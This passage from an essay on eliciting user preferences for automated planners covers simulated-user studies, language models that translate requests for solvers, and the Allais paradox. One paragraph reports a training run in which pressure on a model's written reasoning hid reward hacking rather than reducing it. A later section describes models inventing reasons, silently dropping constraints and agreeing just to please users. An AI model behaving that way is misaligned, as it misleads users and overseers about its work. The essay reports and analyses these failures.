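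Because the program can work out which plans the user would accept, the researchers can score the revised request itself. Recall is the share of acceptable plans that the request allows, and precision is the share of allowed plans that are acceptable. Both give more weight to plans the user would clearly like or dislike than to borderline ones. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

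A request that allows every plan has perfect recall but almost no precision. In travel, the typical request allows trillions of itineraries, and the user would accept about one in 1,700 of them.

A single correct exception raised one planner's acceptance rate on travel requests from 12 to 55 percent. The gain varied with the planner and the task. A second planner rose from 14 to 47 percent on the same requests. On shopping requests, the first planner rose from 26 to 38 percent and the second from 22 to 57 percent.

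Agents rarely found such exceptions by themselves. Across 14 combinations of language model and agent software, the revised travel requests allowed at most 32 percent of the acceptable plans, while the request with the correct exception allowed 54 percent. Three quarters of the agents' actions were either questions or checks they ran without the user, and only a tenth showed the user a plan.

To separate the method from the model, Zhang and colleagues then restricted one model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, to a single kind of interaction at a time:

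| What the agent did | Recall | Precision | F1 | Plans accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asked about one preference at a time | 9.6 | 14.7 | 5.3 | 22% |
| Revised the request without the user | 22.9 | 6.9 | 3.5 | 19% |
| Showed single plans outside the request | 43.6 | 14.2 | 15.0 | 35% |
| Showed pairs of plans to test a trade-off | 28.6 | 14.6 | 12.3 | 26% |

The scores are averages over 88 requests, so F1 can't be calculated from the other two figures in its row. Showing single plans scored 9.7 points higher on F1 than asking questions, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.0 to 15.0. With another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the difference was 11.2 points.

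For example, a couple planning a trip from Newark to Savannah asked for restaurants with no more than two cuisines on the menu, but cared far more about cheap meals, which they hadn't mentioned. The agent that could only ask questions asked all ten of its questions and learned, among other things, that the couple preferred less variety. It submitted the original request unchanged. The agent that showed plans offered an itinerary whose restaurants averaged three cuisines, and the couple accepted it. After ten plans, its revised request covered 46 percent of what they would accept.

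However, the experiment's rules put asking at a disadvantage. The agent could ask only about the direction or importance of a preference, not about cut-offs or trade-offs. A single question such as "Would you accept more cuisines if the meals were cheaper?" might have solved the problem. The study therefore shows only that showing plans works better than asking about one preference at a time, not that it works better than asking questions in general.

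Better revisions of the request also didn't always lead to better plans. When the same model could mix methods, the user accepted 31 to 36 percent of the resulting plans, about the same as the 35 percent for showing plans alone. Showing plans let in many acceptable itineraries but also many unacceptable ones. Acceptance stopped rising after about four units of feedback, even though recall kept improving. An agent that has shown four plans may therefore do better to spend the rest of its budget ruling out unacceptable itineraries.

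### How far to trust the simulated users

Zhang and colleagues checked their simulated users against 20 students. Each student read about six travellers and chose between a plan that met the traveller's request and one that didn't. The plan that didn't meet the request had another advantage, which the traveller valued in half the cases and didn't care about in the other half. Most students agreed with the simulated user in 11 of the 12 scenarios, and they split evenly in the other. Individual choices matched the simulated user's 76 percent of the time. No fixed set of answers could have scored higher, because the students disagreed among themselves.

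This supports the way the simulated users judge plans, but the students were choosing for somebody else, whose preferences they had in writing. They also didn't go through ten rounds of questions or itineraries. Reading a three-day itinerary takes longer than answering a question about cuisine, yet the study counted each as one unit. If a plan took four times as much effort as a question, ten units would allow only two plans and two questions.

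The simulated users also had fixed preferences from the start, so the study doesn't test whether looking at plans helps people construct preferences. Showing plans worked better because users' reactions to a whole itinerary revealed information about trade-offs that the permitted questions couldn't. Seeing plans might help real people even more, or the order of the plans might push them towards preferences they would later regret. Each request also contained only one planted trade-off, while real requests can contain several hidden ones.

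### What the plans may never show

People may notice some preferences only when a plan violates them, so they may never mention those preferences if no displayed plan does. This is most dangerous for strict limits and rare outcomes. A traveller with a nut allergy may approve three itineraries that list each restaurant's price and rating, because nothing on the screen reminds them of the allergy. ReSHAPE gives little evidence about such cases, since its users always included their deal-breaker in the original request.

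The same problem arises with the china. If a program simulates ten trips to show the mover what might happen, and each trip has a 5 percent chance of breakage, there is a 60 percent chance that nothing breaks in any of them. The mover could then approve the plan without ever considering what a broken set would mean to them. If an accident happens once in a thousand trips, the mover has a 99 percent chance of not seeing it in ten simulations.

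A question can address the rare outcome directly. Regan and Boutilier's program can ask about any action in any state, including states it would seldom reach. Its method of choosing questions would also work well here if the initial ranges reflected the designer's actual uncertainty. Suppose half a load is worth between 4 and 8, and broken china between −200 and −10. The packed trip delivers half a load 95 percent of the time, so that range has a priority of 0.95 × 4 = 3.8. Breakage happens only 5 percent of the time, but its range is 190 wide, so its priority is 0.05 × 190 = 9.5. The program would ask about breakage first. If the designer had assumed that breakage was worth between −110 and −90, its priority would have been 1, and the program would have asked about the half load first.

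Asking first also suits users who already know what they want. Thompson, Göker and Langley (2002) built the Adaptive Place Advisor, which helps people choose a restaurant by asking about one attribute at a time and shows complete options once few remain. Someone who knows they want cheap Thai food nearby can answer quickly and does not need to look through examples.

### Combining the two

The evidence favours plans for finding trade-offs and questions for finding limits. With a budget of about ten interactions, a program could divide them like this:

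1. Ask one or two questions about anything that would make a plan unacceptable, and about the worst outcomes in the model, however unlikely they are.
2. Show three or four plans. Include at least one that breaks a stated preference in return for a clear benefit, but stay within the limits from step 1.
3. Calculate the remaining regret. If two plans are still in contention, ask about whatever separates them, or show them side by side.
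4. Stop when the most the user could lose is worth less than the effort of another answer.

The order has better support than the numbers. ReSHAPE's agents made most of their progress with the first few plans, but nobody has tested this split, and a user who can state their trade-offs clearly may need fewer plans and more questions. A program should also switch methods when one isn't working, for example by showing a plan after two answers of "it depends", or by asking what is wrong after two unexplained rejections.

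The last step matters most when the choice is close. If the mover can't decide whether half a load is worth 5 or 6, packing half could be at most 0.25 points worse than staying at home, so the program should recommend the trip without asking the mover any more questions.

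## Letting a language model carry the conversation

Somebody has to turn the user's remarks into formulas and the planner's results into sentences. Klein planned to do this with scripts and stored phrases, and Eifler's tool offered a fixed set of questions. A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can handle almost any wording. It turns the user's words into constraints or utilities, a separate planner or solver computes the plan, and the language model puts the computed reasons into words. (A solver is a general program for finding the best solution to a mathematical problem.)

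### One complaint, from words to a new plan

Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin (2026), in *Let's Have a Conversation*, built a system like this for school start times in San Francisco. Ten schools must each start at 7:50, 8:40 or 9:30. The district wants to spread students across the three times so that it needs fewer buses, and to stay close to the current timetable. The solver minimises a weighted sum of the number of students at the busiest start time and the average change in start time, in minutes.

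A smaller version with invented numbers shows what happens to a complaint. School A has 600 students and B has 500, and both now start at 8:00. School C has 400 students and starts at 8:40, and D has 300 and starts at 9:30. A schedule gets one penalty point for each student at the busiest time and ten for each minute by which a school's start moves. The schedule with the lowest total moves A and B to 7:50 and leaves C and D unchanged. It has 1,100 students at the busiest time and 20 minutes of change, for a total of 1,300 points.

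A parent looks at this schedule and says there are too many early starts. The system then takes five steps:

1. The language model interprets the complaint as a limit on the number of schools that start at 7:50, and proposes a limit of one. If x is 1 for a school that starts at 7:50 and 0 for any other, the new constraint is x(A) + x(B) + x(C) + x(D) ≤ 1.
2. The program reads this back as "At most one school may start at 7:50", and the parent agrees.
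3. The solver runs again and moves B to 8:40. The busiest time now has 900 students, the changes add up to 50 minutes, and the cost is 1,400.
4. The program also has the solver work out the best schedule that moves A instead. This costs 1,500, because it puts 1,000 students at 8:40.
5. The language model writes the answer: "School B now starts at 8:40. This adds 30 minutes of change, but only 900 students start at the busiest time. Moving school A instead would make that 1,000."

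Every number in the answer comes from the solver. The limit of one, however, came from the language model, and other translations of the same complaint would have given different schedules:

| What the language model adds | Schools left at 7:50 | Cost before penalties |
|---|---|---|
| At most one school at 7:50 | A | 1,400 |
| No school at 7:50 | None | 2,200 |
| No 7:50 start for school A | B | 1,500 |
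| A penalty of 50 for each school at 7:50 | A and B | 1,300 |
| A penalty of 500 for each school at 7:50 | A | 1,400 |

With a penalty of 50, the parent would get the same schedule again and might conclude that the system had ignored them.

*SAILOR* (2026) describes an assistant that looks for numbers the user never gave, asks about them, and solves the problem again. In tests with an idealised simulated user, this gave more accurate results than keeping the language model's guesses. Using a different language model for the translation changed the results by tens of percentage points, while the order of the questions made too little difference to measure. For a system like this, improving the translation is therefore more urgent than choosing the best next question.

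### From what-if questions to revised requests

*Large Language Models for Supply Chain Optimization* (Li, Mellou and colleagues, 2023) describes OptiGuide, an early Microsoft system of this kind for staff who have to understand a supply plan but cannot program a solver. In the paper's example, a coffee company's planner asks what would happen if supplier 1 could not ship to roastery 2. The language model writes a line of code that sets this shipment to zero, and a safeguard checks the code for errors. The solver then finds the best plan under the new condition, and the language model compares the new plan's cost with the original's. The language model never receives the company's data.

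With GPT-4, OptiGuide passed 93 percent of its tests when the prompt included examples of the same type of question, and at best 84 percent when it did not. A test usually contained 10 to 30 versions of a question, and the system had to answer all of them correctly to pass. Microsoft also used OptiGuide to plan server deliveries for Azure, its cloud business. Answering one what-if question there had previously taken more than three operators and an engineer. Early feedback from staff was positive, but Li and colleagues did not measure whether anyone made better decisions.

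Later systems kept this design, which *Large Language Models for Supply Chain Decisions* (2025) also describes. *OptiChat* (2025) adds sensitivity analysis. If the user asks about a small change to a limit, the program can use figures that the solver has already produced. These figures hold only near the current solution, so the program solves the problem again for larger changes. The shortcut also requires quantities that can vary smoothly. Whether a school starts at 7:50 is a yes-or-no choice, so the school planner has to solve the problem again for every such question.

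OptiGuide answers hypothetical questions but leaves the user's objectives as they were. The language model in the San Francisco system can change them with four tools, which fix or forbid a school's start time, change the weight on an objective, set an upper limit on an objective, and remove a constraint. Drossman and colleagues tested it on 436 simulated parents, principals and officials. Each was a language model with a hidden utility function and instructions to talk like a person in that role, for instance by saying that drop-off before 8 is hard for the family. The researchers compared four designs:

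| Design | Conversations that reached the best possible schedule |
|---|---|
| General chatbot that writes its own code | 31% |
| The same, with a description of the problem and a basic model | 50% |
| The same, with readable schedules in place of raw solver output | 55% |
| Four fixed tools in place of free code | 65% |

Conversation made an even larger difference. When the simulated user could send only one message, the best design succeeded 17 percent of the time, or 26 percent if the user tried to fit everything into it. Vague users succeeded less often than precise ones, by 57 to 73 percent.

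Success rates would probably be lower with real parents. The simulated users could call a function that checked whether a schedule was the best possible one for them, so they knew when to keep complaining. The main tests used GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, and the specialised designs had a smaller advantage with the newer GPT-5.

The fixed tools prevent programming errors, but they can't limit how many schools start at 7:50. To deal with the parent's complaint, the language model would have to pick a school and forbid 7:50 there, a choice the solver should make. If it picked A, the schedule would cost 1,500 when 1,400 was possible.

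Fouilhé and colleagues applied the same division of labour to goal conflicts. One language model translates questions, another translates new goals, and a third explains the conflicts that the planner finds. For example, the goal "never bring kids shopping" becomes a formula requiring that the children not be at the store at any step of the plan. A fourth model suggests questions, because people in a pilot study had struggled to think of them. Participants in the main study took about 62 percent of their questions from these suggestions.

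The 66 people who used the language models averaged 20.8 points, not significantly more than the template group's 20.5, so the language models did not clearly lead to better plans. These users asked half as many questions as the template group, though one question could trigger several queries to the planner, and they rated the explanations as more helpful.

The researchers checked 100 questions and found that the system had translated 91 correctly. Some of the errors only led to an unnecessary request for clarification. In others, the language model treated a question as a follow-up and answered it without running the new calculation that the question required. The study did not test the translation of goals, which the researchers had switched off so that everyone would solve the same problem. It also did not measure whether the explanations matched the conflicts the planner had found. The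 91 percent figure therefore does not measure how often the system would mistranslate a new requirement or misreport a reason.

### When the language model plans by itself

A language model can also write a plan directly and then explain it. *ASTOR* (Goel, Alimohammadi and Daw, 2026) compared direct planning with using a solver on 355 problems that mix strict requirements with preferences. The language model got 53 percent right when it answered directly and 84 percent when it wrote a program for a solver. The paper's own method, also called ASTOR, got 88.5 percent right. It has the language model write the problem in a restricted formal language, which ordinary software then checks and converts into solver code.

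Fifteen of these problems were nurse rosters. Direct answers never gave the best roster, and in 13 cases they broke a strict requirement or gave no roster at all. Solver programs found the best roster in nine cases and came within two penalty points of it in the other six.

Most of the improvement came from using any solver at all, and only about five points came from ASTOR's formal language. A current AI agent can write and run a solver program without help, so it can divide the work in the same way. Somebody can then inspect the resulting formula and run it again, whereas an agent that writes out a schedule directly leaves only its own account of how it chose.

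That account may not match what produced the plan. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) sets out Google's approach to safety for one of its newest models. In a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), the model's safety card describes a small training run, not part of any released model, that put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. Words related to reward hacking (taking shortcuts to score well without doing the task as intended) became 61 percent less frequent over the run, but signs of such shortcuts in the solutions themselves rose by 26 percent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. In a comparable run without this pressure, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start.

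This happened in one small training run, so the percentages don't apply to a chatbot that plans a school timetable. But the run shows that a model's reasoning can start to look more honest while its behaviour gets worse, which would have misled a reader who had only the text. With a solver, the same reader could change a constraint, rerun the calculation, and see whether the stated reason holds.

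### Four failures and a check for each

A solver doesn't prevent errors in translation, because it finds the best answer to the problem it is given, even if that is the wrong problem. Goel and colleagues found six wrong solutions from ASTOR in one set of 75 problems. In five of them, the language model had added the preferences and the cost into one sum, so the solver could choose a lower-cost plan that violated preferences that should have come first. In the sixth, the language model had given the highest priority to the wishes that the user had said to give up first.

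The same mistake would produce the wrong schedule for a parent who says that avoiding early starts is more important than anything else. The right schedule has no school starting at 7:50 and costs 2,200. A penalty of 500 for each early start would leave school A at 7:50, because moving it as well would add 800 to the cost.

The program can check for a *mistranslated requirement* by reading it back in plain words, which it should produce from the formula. If it produces them from the user's sentence, it may repeat the request correctly while the solver receives something else. For the penalty, the words could be "I will allow an early start if avoiding it adds more than 500 points to the cost", which this parent would reject. Fouilhé and colleagues' system tells users how it interpreted a question before it answers. Reading back also helps with ambiguous requests. Li and colleagues give the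 example of a planner who asks to receive an order "fifteen days earlier", which could mean earlier than today, than the planned date or than the deadline.

Reading back won't catch every fault. Li and colleagues saw code that ran without errors but was wrong, for example because it matched text incorrectly. If the new constraint referred to "7:50" but the data stored the time as "07:50", the constraint might not apply to any school. The program should also count the early starts in the finished schedule.

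An *invented reason* is harder for the user to notice. For example, the language model might explain that school B moved because its students are older and can travel later, which sounds sensible even though the solver has no information about age. The program can prevent this by removing any claim that no solver result supports. A claim about a cause needs a second calculation. If the explanation is that B moved because of the new limit, the program can remove the limit, solve again, and check whether B goes back to 7:50.

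The third failure, a *silently dropped constraint*, is most likely when no plan meets all the requirements. Suppose the parent wants no school to start at 7:50, and the transport office allows at most 800 students to start at any one time. The district has 1,800 students and only two start times left, so at least 900 must start together. *ORPilot* (2026) describes a system that, when it finds no feasible plan, tells the language model to revise the problem and try again. This works if the language model has made a modelling mistake. Here, however, the requirements conflict, so the only way to get a schedule is to change one of them.

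*ORPilot* proposes that a program first distinguish these two cases. If the requirements conflict, it should show the user a minimal conflict. An ordinary program can also compare the specification before and after each revision, and list every constraint that was removed or loosened. The size of a change is a poor guide to whether the user will mind it. *Multi-Objective Infeasibility Diagnosis for Routing Problems Using Large Language Models* (2025) criticises most existing repair methods for seeking the smallest adjustment and often overlooking what the user prefers. Raising the limit from 800 to 900 may look minor, but the district may not have the buses. The parent might rather accept one early start, which would be enough to meet the original limit.

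Finally, a language model may *agree just to please* the user. If the parent says that moving school A would surely have been just as good, a reply that agrees would be wrong by 100 points. The program should not confirm or withdraw a claim about a plan until the solver has made the comparison. Designers can test whether the model agrees to please by asking the question twice, once in favour of moving A and once in favour of moving B. Both replies should contain the same costs. If the parent simply wants A to start later, the program should add that preference to the specification.

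### What a formal model leaves out

Some people would rather let the language model do the whole job, because formal models omit much of what users care about. A parent may mention dark winter mornings, a younger brother at another school or a teenager's job. A language model can take all of these into account at once, but San Francisco's four tools have no place for most of them. *LAPPI* (2025) points out that users don't know a solver's limits. Someone who says "I want to have an early lunch" is asking for a time constraint, which may need a different kind of solver from the one the designer chose. If the program translates the remark into the closest formula it supports, the result may be worse than a plan from a language model that simply moves lunch earlier.

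Formal models are also expensive to build. Drossman and colleagues describe the usual process as a series of meetings, prototypes and revisions that only well-funded organisations can afford. OptiGuide needed engineers to design its database and helper functions for each application. A family with an afternoon to plan will never hire such a team, so they are better off with a decent plan from a chatbot, even if a formal model could produce a better one.

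A language model can reduce this effort by writing new constraints as users ask for them. *I Want It That Way* (Lawless, Schoeffer and colleagues, 2023) describes MeetMate, a system that does this for scheduling meetings. A user may not realise that they want a 15-minute break until they see more than two hours of meetings in a row, and a fixed list of preferences might not include that. MeetMate's language model writes the preference as a short function, which the solver uses to suggest another time. In the paper's comparison, such functions agreed closely with versions written by human experts.

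New code brings back the silent errors that fixed tools are meant to prevent. A system could use fixed tools for common requests and write new constraints only for the rest. It could then test each new constraint on one plan that the user calls acceptable and one that the user calls unacceptable. The language model can still raise a concern that no formula can represent, as long as it tells the user that the solver ignored that concern. The parent could then read that school B starts at 8:40 and that the calculation left out who has to wait for the bus in the dark.

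## Deciding whether the model or the user's view should change

A user may still reject the plan with the highest expected utility after a program has translated all their remarks correctly and explained the result. If the model misrepresents what the user wants, it should be corrected, but if the user has misjudged the plan, changing the model would carry that mistake into all its later advice.

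Klein described two stances on whether the model or the user's view should change when they disagree. On the prescriptive stance, people use a model to work out how they ought to choose. Its recommendations can go against their intuitions, and a good justification may rightly change their minds. On the descriptive stance, a model represents how a person actually chooses, so if its choice differs from theirs, the model is wrong and has to change.

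Suppose an operator wants to use the expensive printer, but the model scores moving the file to disk at 0.85 and expensive printing at 0.80. Under the prescriptive stance, the program shows the operator that expensive printing uses $100 worth of paper and clears the queue more slowly, then lets the operator reconsider. Under the descriptive stance, it raises the weight on turnaround until expensive printing ranks first. Raising the weight from 0.25 to about 0.31 is enough if the other weights keep their proportions.

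Klein leaned towards the prescriptive stance. When operators ranked the same actions differently, he inferred that some of them must be wrong, since one ranking had to be the best. That follows only if all the operators had the same priorities. An operator who cares more about the file's owner than about paper could rank the actions differently without being wrong. A program can therefore show users that a choice conflicts with their own priorities, but it has no basis for prescribing what those priorities should be.

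### Choices that no utilities can fit

Sometimes a user's choices conflict with the rule of maximising expected utility itself. The French economist Maurice Allais devised the best-known case in 1952. Mongin (2019), in *The Allais paradox*, gives the original prizes in millions of French francs. They are easiest to compare as a draw from 100 numbered tickets:

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
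|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| B | 0 | 500 | 100 |
| C | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 500 | 0 |

A person chooses first between A and B, then between C and D. Many people pick A because it is certain. They then pick D, because a 10 percent chance of winning feels much like an 11 percent chance and the prize is five times as large. Allais thought that very prudent people would choose this way.

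If u is the person's utility for each prize, preferring A to B means that

u(100) > 0.10 u(500) + 0.89 u(100) + 0.01 u(0),

and preferring D to C means that

0.10 u(500) + 0.90 u(0) > 0.11 u(100) + 0.89 u(0).

Subtracting 0.89 u(100) from both sides of the first line gives 0.11 u(100) > 0.10 u(500) + 0.01 u(0). Subtracting 0.89 u(0) from both sides of the second gives the opposite inequality, 0.10 u(500) + 0.01 u(0) > 0.11 u(100). If winning nothing has a utility of 0 and winning 500 million has a utility of 10, the utility of winning 100 million would have to be both more and less than 9.09.

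These choices violate the independence axiom, one of the assumptions behind expected utility. The axiom requires a preference between two options to stay the same when each is mixed in the same proportion with the same third option. Tickets 12 to 100 pay the same under A as under B, and the same under C as under D. Without those tickets, choosing between A and B is identical to choosing between C and D.

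The mover could present a planner with the same problem. They might prefer moving half the china for certain to a gamble with an 89 percent chance of moving half, a 10 percent chance of moving all of it and a 1 percent chance of moving none. They might also prefer a 10 percent chance of moving all of it to an 11 percent chance of moving half. No utility for moving half the china fits both preferences, so the program can't account for them by adjusting that utility.

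Adding an outcome to the model can sometimes resolve the conflict. Someone who picks B and draws ticket 1 wins nothing and also knows that they gave up a certain 100 million. If 100 million has a utility of 8, B's expected utility is 0.10 × 10 + 0.89 × 8 = 8.12, plus 0.01 times the utility of that outcome. If that outcome's utility is below −12, A is better than B, while D is still better than C. The program would be treating regret as a missing objective, as it did with the operator's time. But if it adds a new outcome after every awkward choice, it can make any behaviour look consistent. It should add regret only if the user recognises it as a reason and would give it weight in other decisions too.

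### Savage's second thoughts

According to Mongin, Allais meant his example as an argument about what a rational person would choose, but economists later used it mainly as evidence that real people do not maximise expected utility. Allais's main opponents included the statistician Leonard Savage, who was then developing his own axioms for rational choice.

*Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning* (Dietrich, Staras and Sugden, 2020) describes how Allais put a version of the problem to Savage over lunch at a conference in Paris. Savage chose the equivalents of A and D, which broke one of his own axioms. He later looked at the options again and switched from D to C. He still felt drawn to his first answers, but wrote that in changing one of them he had "corrected an error".

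The ticket table shows how such reasoning can work. C and D pay the same on tickets 12 to 100. On tickets 1 to 11, C gives a certain 100 million and D gives a 10 in 11 chance of 500 million. Someone who chose A over B because they wanted the certain money on those tickets has the same reason to choose C over D.

Savage found a new way to look at the gambles. Dietrich and colleagues point out that he did not start from the belief that rationality required him to be consistent, and the philosopher John Broome has questioned whether people can reason from such a belief to having consistent preferences. A planner could follow Savage's example by laying out the cases in which two plans differ, which would help the user more than a message that their answers are inconsistent.

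Savage could also have restored consistency by keeping D and switching from A to B. An inconsistency shows that some preference has to change, but not which one. The same is true of someone who prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. Dietrich and colleagues therefore accept that Savage corrected an error by his own standards, but deny that his example entitles outsiders to identify and correct errors in other people's choices.

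The decision analyst Ralph Keeney, whom Klein quotes, defended the axioms because many decision makers want to follow them. He argued that if people break them when choosing unaided, that is a reason to offer them analysis. The economist Itzhak Gilboa has proposed a way to test this claim. He calls behaviour rational for a person if they do not want to change it after seeing it analysed.

### Whether arguments change people's choices

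Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky ran an early test of this kind in 1974. They gave 29 people a version of Allais's problem, showed each person an argument against their choices, and asked them to choose again. Breaking the axiom remained the most common pattern. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, note the small sample and hypothetical choices.

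Researchers have since repeated the test with 147 people and real payments. Of the 60 who first broke the axiom, 32 followed it after reading Savage's argument. Of the 87 who first followed it, 33 broke it after reading Allais's. Only 19 percent broke the axiom both times, but the share who broke it was about 41 percent both before and after the arguments, so the group as a whole moved no closer to expected utility.

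In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) instead showed people conflicts between their own answers. Their 110 participants, mostly students, first saw six standard rules of choice, including independence, and decided whether to let each one make a choice for them. They then chose between lotteries that the researchers had selected because people often break these rules on them. Finally, participants saw each conflict between a rule they had accepted and their own choices, and could change their choices, drop the rule or leave the conflict alone.

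Nielsen and Rehbeck mixed in the opposite of each rule to see how readily people would agree to any rule they were shown. One opposite rule, for example, would give C rather than A to someone who prefers A to B and B to C. About 85 percent of participants accepted each standard rule, and about 11 percent accepted each opposite. In a later online experiment, 500 people considered only independence, its opposite and two filler rules.

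| Rule in conflict with the choices | Conflicts | Changed their choices | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six standard rules, laboratory | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| Independence, laboratory | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Independence, online | 471 | 31% | 24% | 40% |
| Opposite of independence, online | 216 | 31% | 22% | 41% |

(In the remaining cases, people made other changes.)

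The first row supports Savage, because people who settled a conflict usually did so by changing their choices. The online results for independence are much weaker evidence, because people changed their choices just as often to fit the opposite rule, which hardly anyone would defend. Some of them may have gone along with whatever rule was on the screen. People who scored below average on a test of careful reasoning were about twice as likely to change their choices to fit independence as to drop it, while those who scored above average were about equally likely to do either.

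*Reconsidering mistakes*, by Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), reanalyses the laboratory data one rule at a time. People revised choices that conflicted with the standard rule clearly more often than choices that conflicted with its opposite for only two of the six rules. One was transitivity, which rules out preferring x to y, y to z and z to x. The other requires that an option chosen from three still be chosen when one of the others is removed. The comparisons for the remaining four rules included very few conflicts with the opposite rule, only seven in one case, so they could easily have missed a real difference. Bayle and colleagues then tested the option-removal rule on 451 new participants and confirmed the original findings, though the effects were smaller.

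Herweg and colleagues changed the experiment to make reasons for breaking a rule easier to see. Their 237 main participants could compare what the two lotteries would pay for each number the computer might draw. They also left out the opposite rules and let people revise all their answers about a rule at once. They called a violation deliberate if the person broke the rule, then at the end rejected it and still broke it. Of the violations they could classify clearly, about 70 percent were deliberate and 30 percent were mistakes.

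In one of their problems, two lotteries each offered a 20 percent chance of €30. The first also offered a 42 percent chance of €9, and the second a 38 percent chance of €9, so the first was better by any ordinary standard. However, there was a 20 percent chance of drawing a number on which the first paid nothing and the second paid €30, and someone might choose the second to avoid regretting the missed €30. In an earlier study with smaller prizes, 42 percent of 90 people chose the worse lottery.

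None of these experiments involved plans that mattered to the participants outside the laboratory. Their results support pointing out a circular preference as a possible slip more than they support assuming that an Allais-type choice is one. In both cases the program should let the user decide.

### Users who reject the rule on purpose

A user who has understood Savage's argument and still chooses A and D may be expressing a considered attitude to certainty. But such preferences can cause trouble in plans with several steps. Suppose the user has chosen D, then learns before the draw is complete that the ticket is between 1 and 11. They now have a 10 in 11 chance of 500 million, and might want to swap it for a certain 100 million, which would mean abandoning the plan they chose at the start.

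The recursive equation for an MDP does not produce this kind of reversal, because the best action in a state does not depend on what might have happened elsewhere. The economist Mark Machina has defended people who reject independence, arguing that the risks they have already run can still matter to their choices. On his view, the user can stick with D because they accepted it as part of a larger gamble. A planner that maximises expected utility cannot represent this reason unless the state includes those earlier risks. If the state leaves them out, the explanation should make clear to the user that the planner's ranking assumes they no longer matter, rather than present that ranking as the only rational one.

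### Challenging a goal

People can also be wrong about what they want in ordinary ways. Researchers in qualitative decision theory, the study of how to reason about decisions without exact numbers, use the example of a man who tells a financial adviser that he wants to retire at 60. He is restless at work, worried about his health and more afraid of financial risk than he used to be. The adviser prepares several plans for retiring at 60, and the man dislikes all of them.

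A program that treated retiring at 60 as a hard constraint would keep searching for a better way to do it. The adviser instead asks why he chose that age, and he finds he has no strong reason. His reasons for keeping his salary and benefits are much better. The adviser adds that many people who retire early are restless and dissatisfied too. He decides to change nothing for at least five years and to try harder to enjoy his job.

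The adviser was right to question the goal, since people often work out their preferences while looking at options. The number 60 was a proxy for other things the client wanted, such as relief from a job he disliked. A planner can similarly prompt the user to explain what a requirement is for, especially when the user rejects every plan that meets it.

The conversation could also have led him to give up something he really valued. He wanted to stop working partly because of his health, and after five more years he might no longer be well enough to enjoy retirement. Figures about dissatisfied retirees may include people who had to retire because they were ill, which would make the figures a poor guide to his future. Before recording the new goal, a careful adviser would bring up his health again and ask whether he still wanted to wait.

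### Persuasion and rationalisation

The experiments on Allais's problem show why a user's agreement is a poor measure of how good an explanation is. Savage's argument and Allais's argument each changed many people's minds, in opposite directions. A planner that presents only one side could persuade a user who would have accepted the other side just as readily.

Wording alone may change the mover's preference. "The china arrives safely on 19 trips in 20" makes the packed trip sound attractive, while "the china breaks on one trip in 20" makes staying at home sound sensible. The program can show both sentences together. If the mover's answer still changes with the order or emphasis, the program should not treat it as a settled utility.

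A more demanding safeguard is to show the strongest case against the recommendation. For the print queue, the program could add: "Expensive printing would get the file to its owner half an hour sooner. It is the better choice if turnaround deserves more than 31 percent of the weight, instead of 25 percent." Klein's WHY command leaves this out. These sentences give the operator a specific reason to disagree and show how much the priorities would have to change to reverse the recommendation.

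Showing users the arguments for both sides will not protect everyone from being swayed. In a related experiment on Allais's problem, people who saw both arguments were about as likely to switch as those who saw only the argument against their choice. The main case for showing both is that users can then give their own reasons for the decision, and someone else can check those reasons.

Rationalisation is the opposite danger. An operator who has already decided on expensive printing can raise the weight on turnaround until the program recommends it, then cite the program as support. An operator who has just remembered that the file's owner has a deadline would enter the same number, so the program cannot distinguish the two.

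An explanation can show users what else a weight commits them to. With 35 percent of the weight on turnaround and the other weights scaled in proportion, expensive printing scores about 0.83 and disk about 0.79. The same weights imply that the operator would accept using $100 worth of paper and slowing the queue to save any other owner half an hour. An operator who wouldn't do that for the next file has a reason that applies only to this one, and should enter it as an exception.

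Klein saw a greater risk in programs that have no explicit theory of choice. When such a program gives a surprising answer, he wrote, programmers can only "hack" at it until it behaves as they want, and they may not know what behaviour they should want. People can still adjust an explicit model until it gives the answer they want, but it leaves a record that others can question. The record would be more useful if the program prompted for the reason behind a change before showing which plan the change would favour.

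### When to stop revising

Klein's rule is to keep revising until the justification convinces the user, so someone who wants a particular answer can stop as soon as it appears. In the 1980s the decision analyst Lawrence Phillips proposed a better rule, based on what he called a requisite model, one that is good enough for the decision at hand. People can recognise such a model because further work on it gives them no new insight. When the model's results conflict with their intuition, they explore the difference, and either the model or the intuition may change.

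After the mover said that half a set was no use, the planner rated staying at home less than a point above making two packed trips. The mover then questioned the value of −100 for broken china. The program can ask whether they would accept an almost one-in-ten risk of breakage to get the whole set moved. Suppose they say yes, because these are everyday plates that they could replace cheaply. Their answer implies a value of about −92.6 or higher for broken china, which makes two packed trips the best plan.

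The program now presents the case for staying at home, which is that it carries no risk to the china. The mover has already considered this and has no further option, fact or objective to add. Nobody knows the exact utility of broken china, but the mover can stop here because two packed trips remain the best of these plans at any value between −92.6 and 0.

Users may also stop raising new objections because they are tired. In an experiment by Nielsen and Rehbeck, people left 31 percent of conflicts unresolved at their first opportunity to revise a given rule and 40 percent at their last, a difference that could be due to chance. In another version, people faced more conflicts and had to pay $1 to choose for themselves, and the figure rose clearly, from 33 to 65 percent. For an important decision, the program should therefore suggest a break or a second person's opinion before it treats silence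 as agreement. Phillips developed his idea through work with groups, whose members can notice what one person has missed.

The mover may also accept every number and still prefer to leave the china where it is. The program should record that they declined the recommendation and leave the utilities unchanged. Lowering the utility of broken china to −120 would produce the plan they chose, but it would also make the planner too cautious the next time they had something breakable to move. If they reject several more plans for similar reasons, that will be better evidence that something is missing from the model.

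## Testing whether explanation and revision help

A mover who has questioned a plan, revised the model and accepted the result may still have a plan that is no better than the first one. Before a team can test whether the effort helped, it has to decide what to measure. Researchers have used four kinds of measure:

| Measure | What the user does | Example with the china |
|---|---|---|
| Liking | Rates the explanation | Says how satisfying it was |
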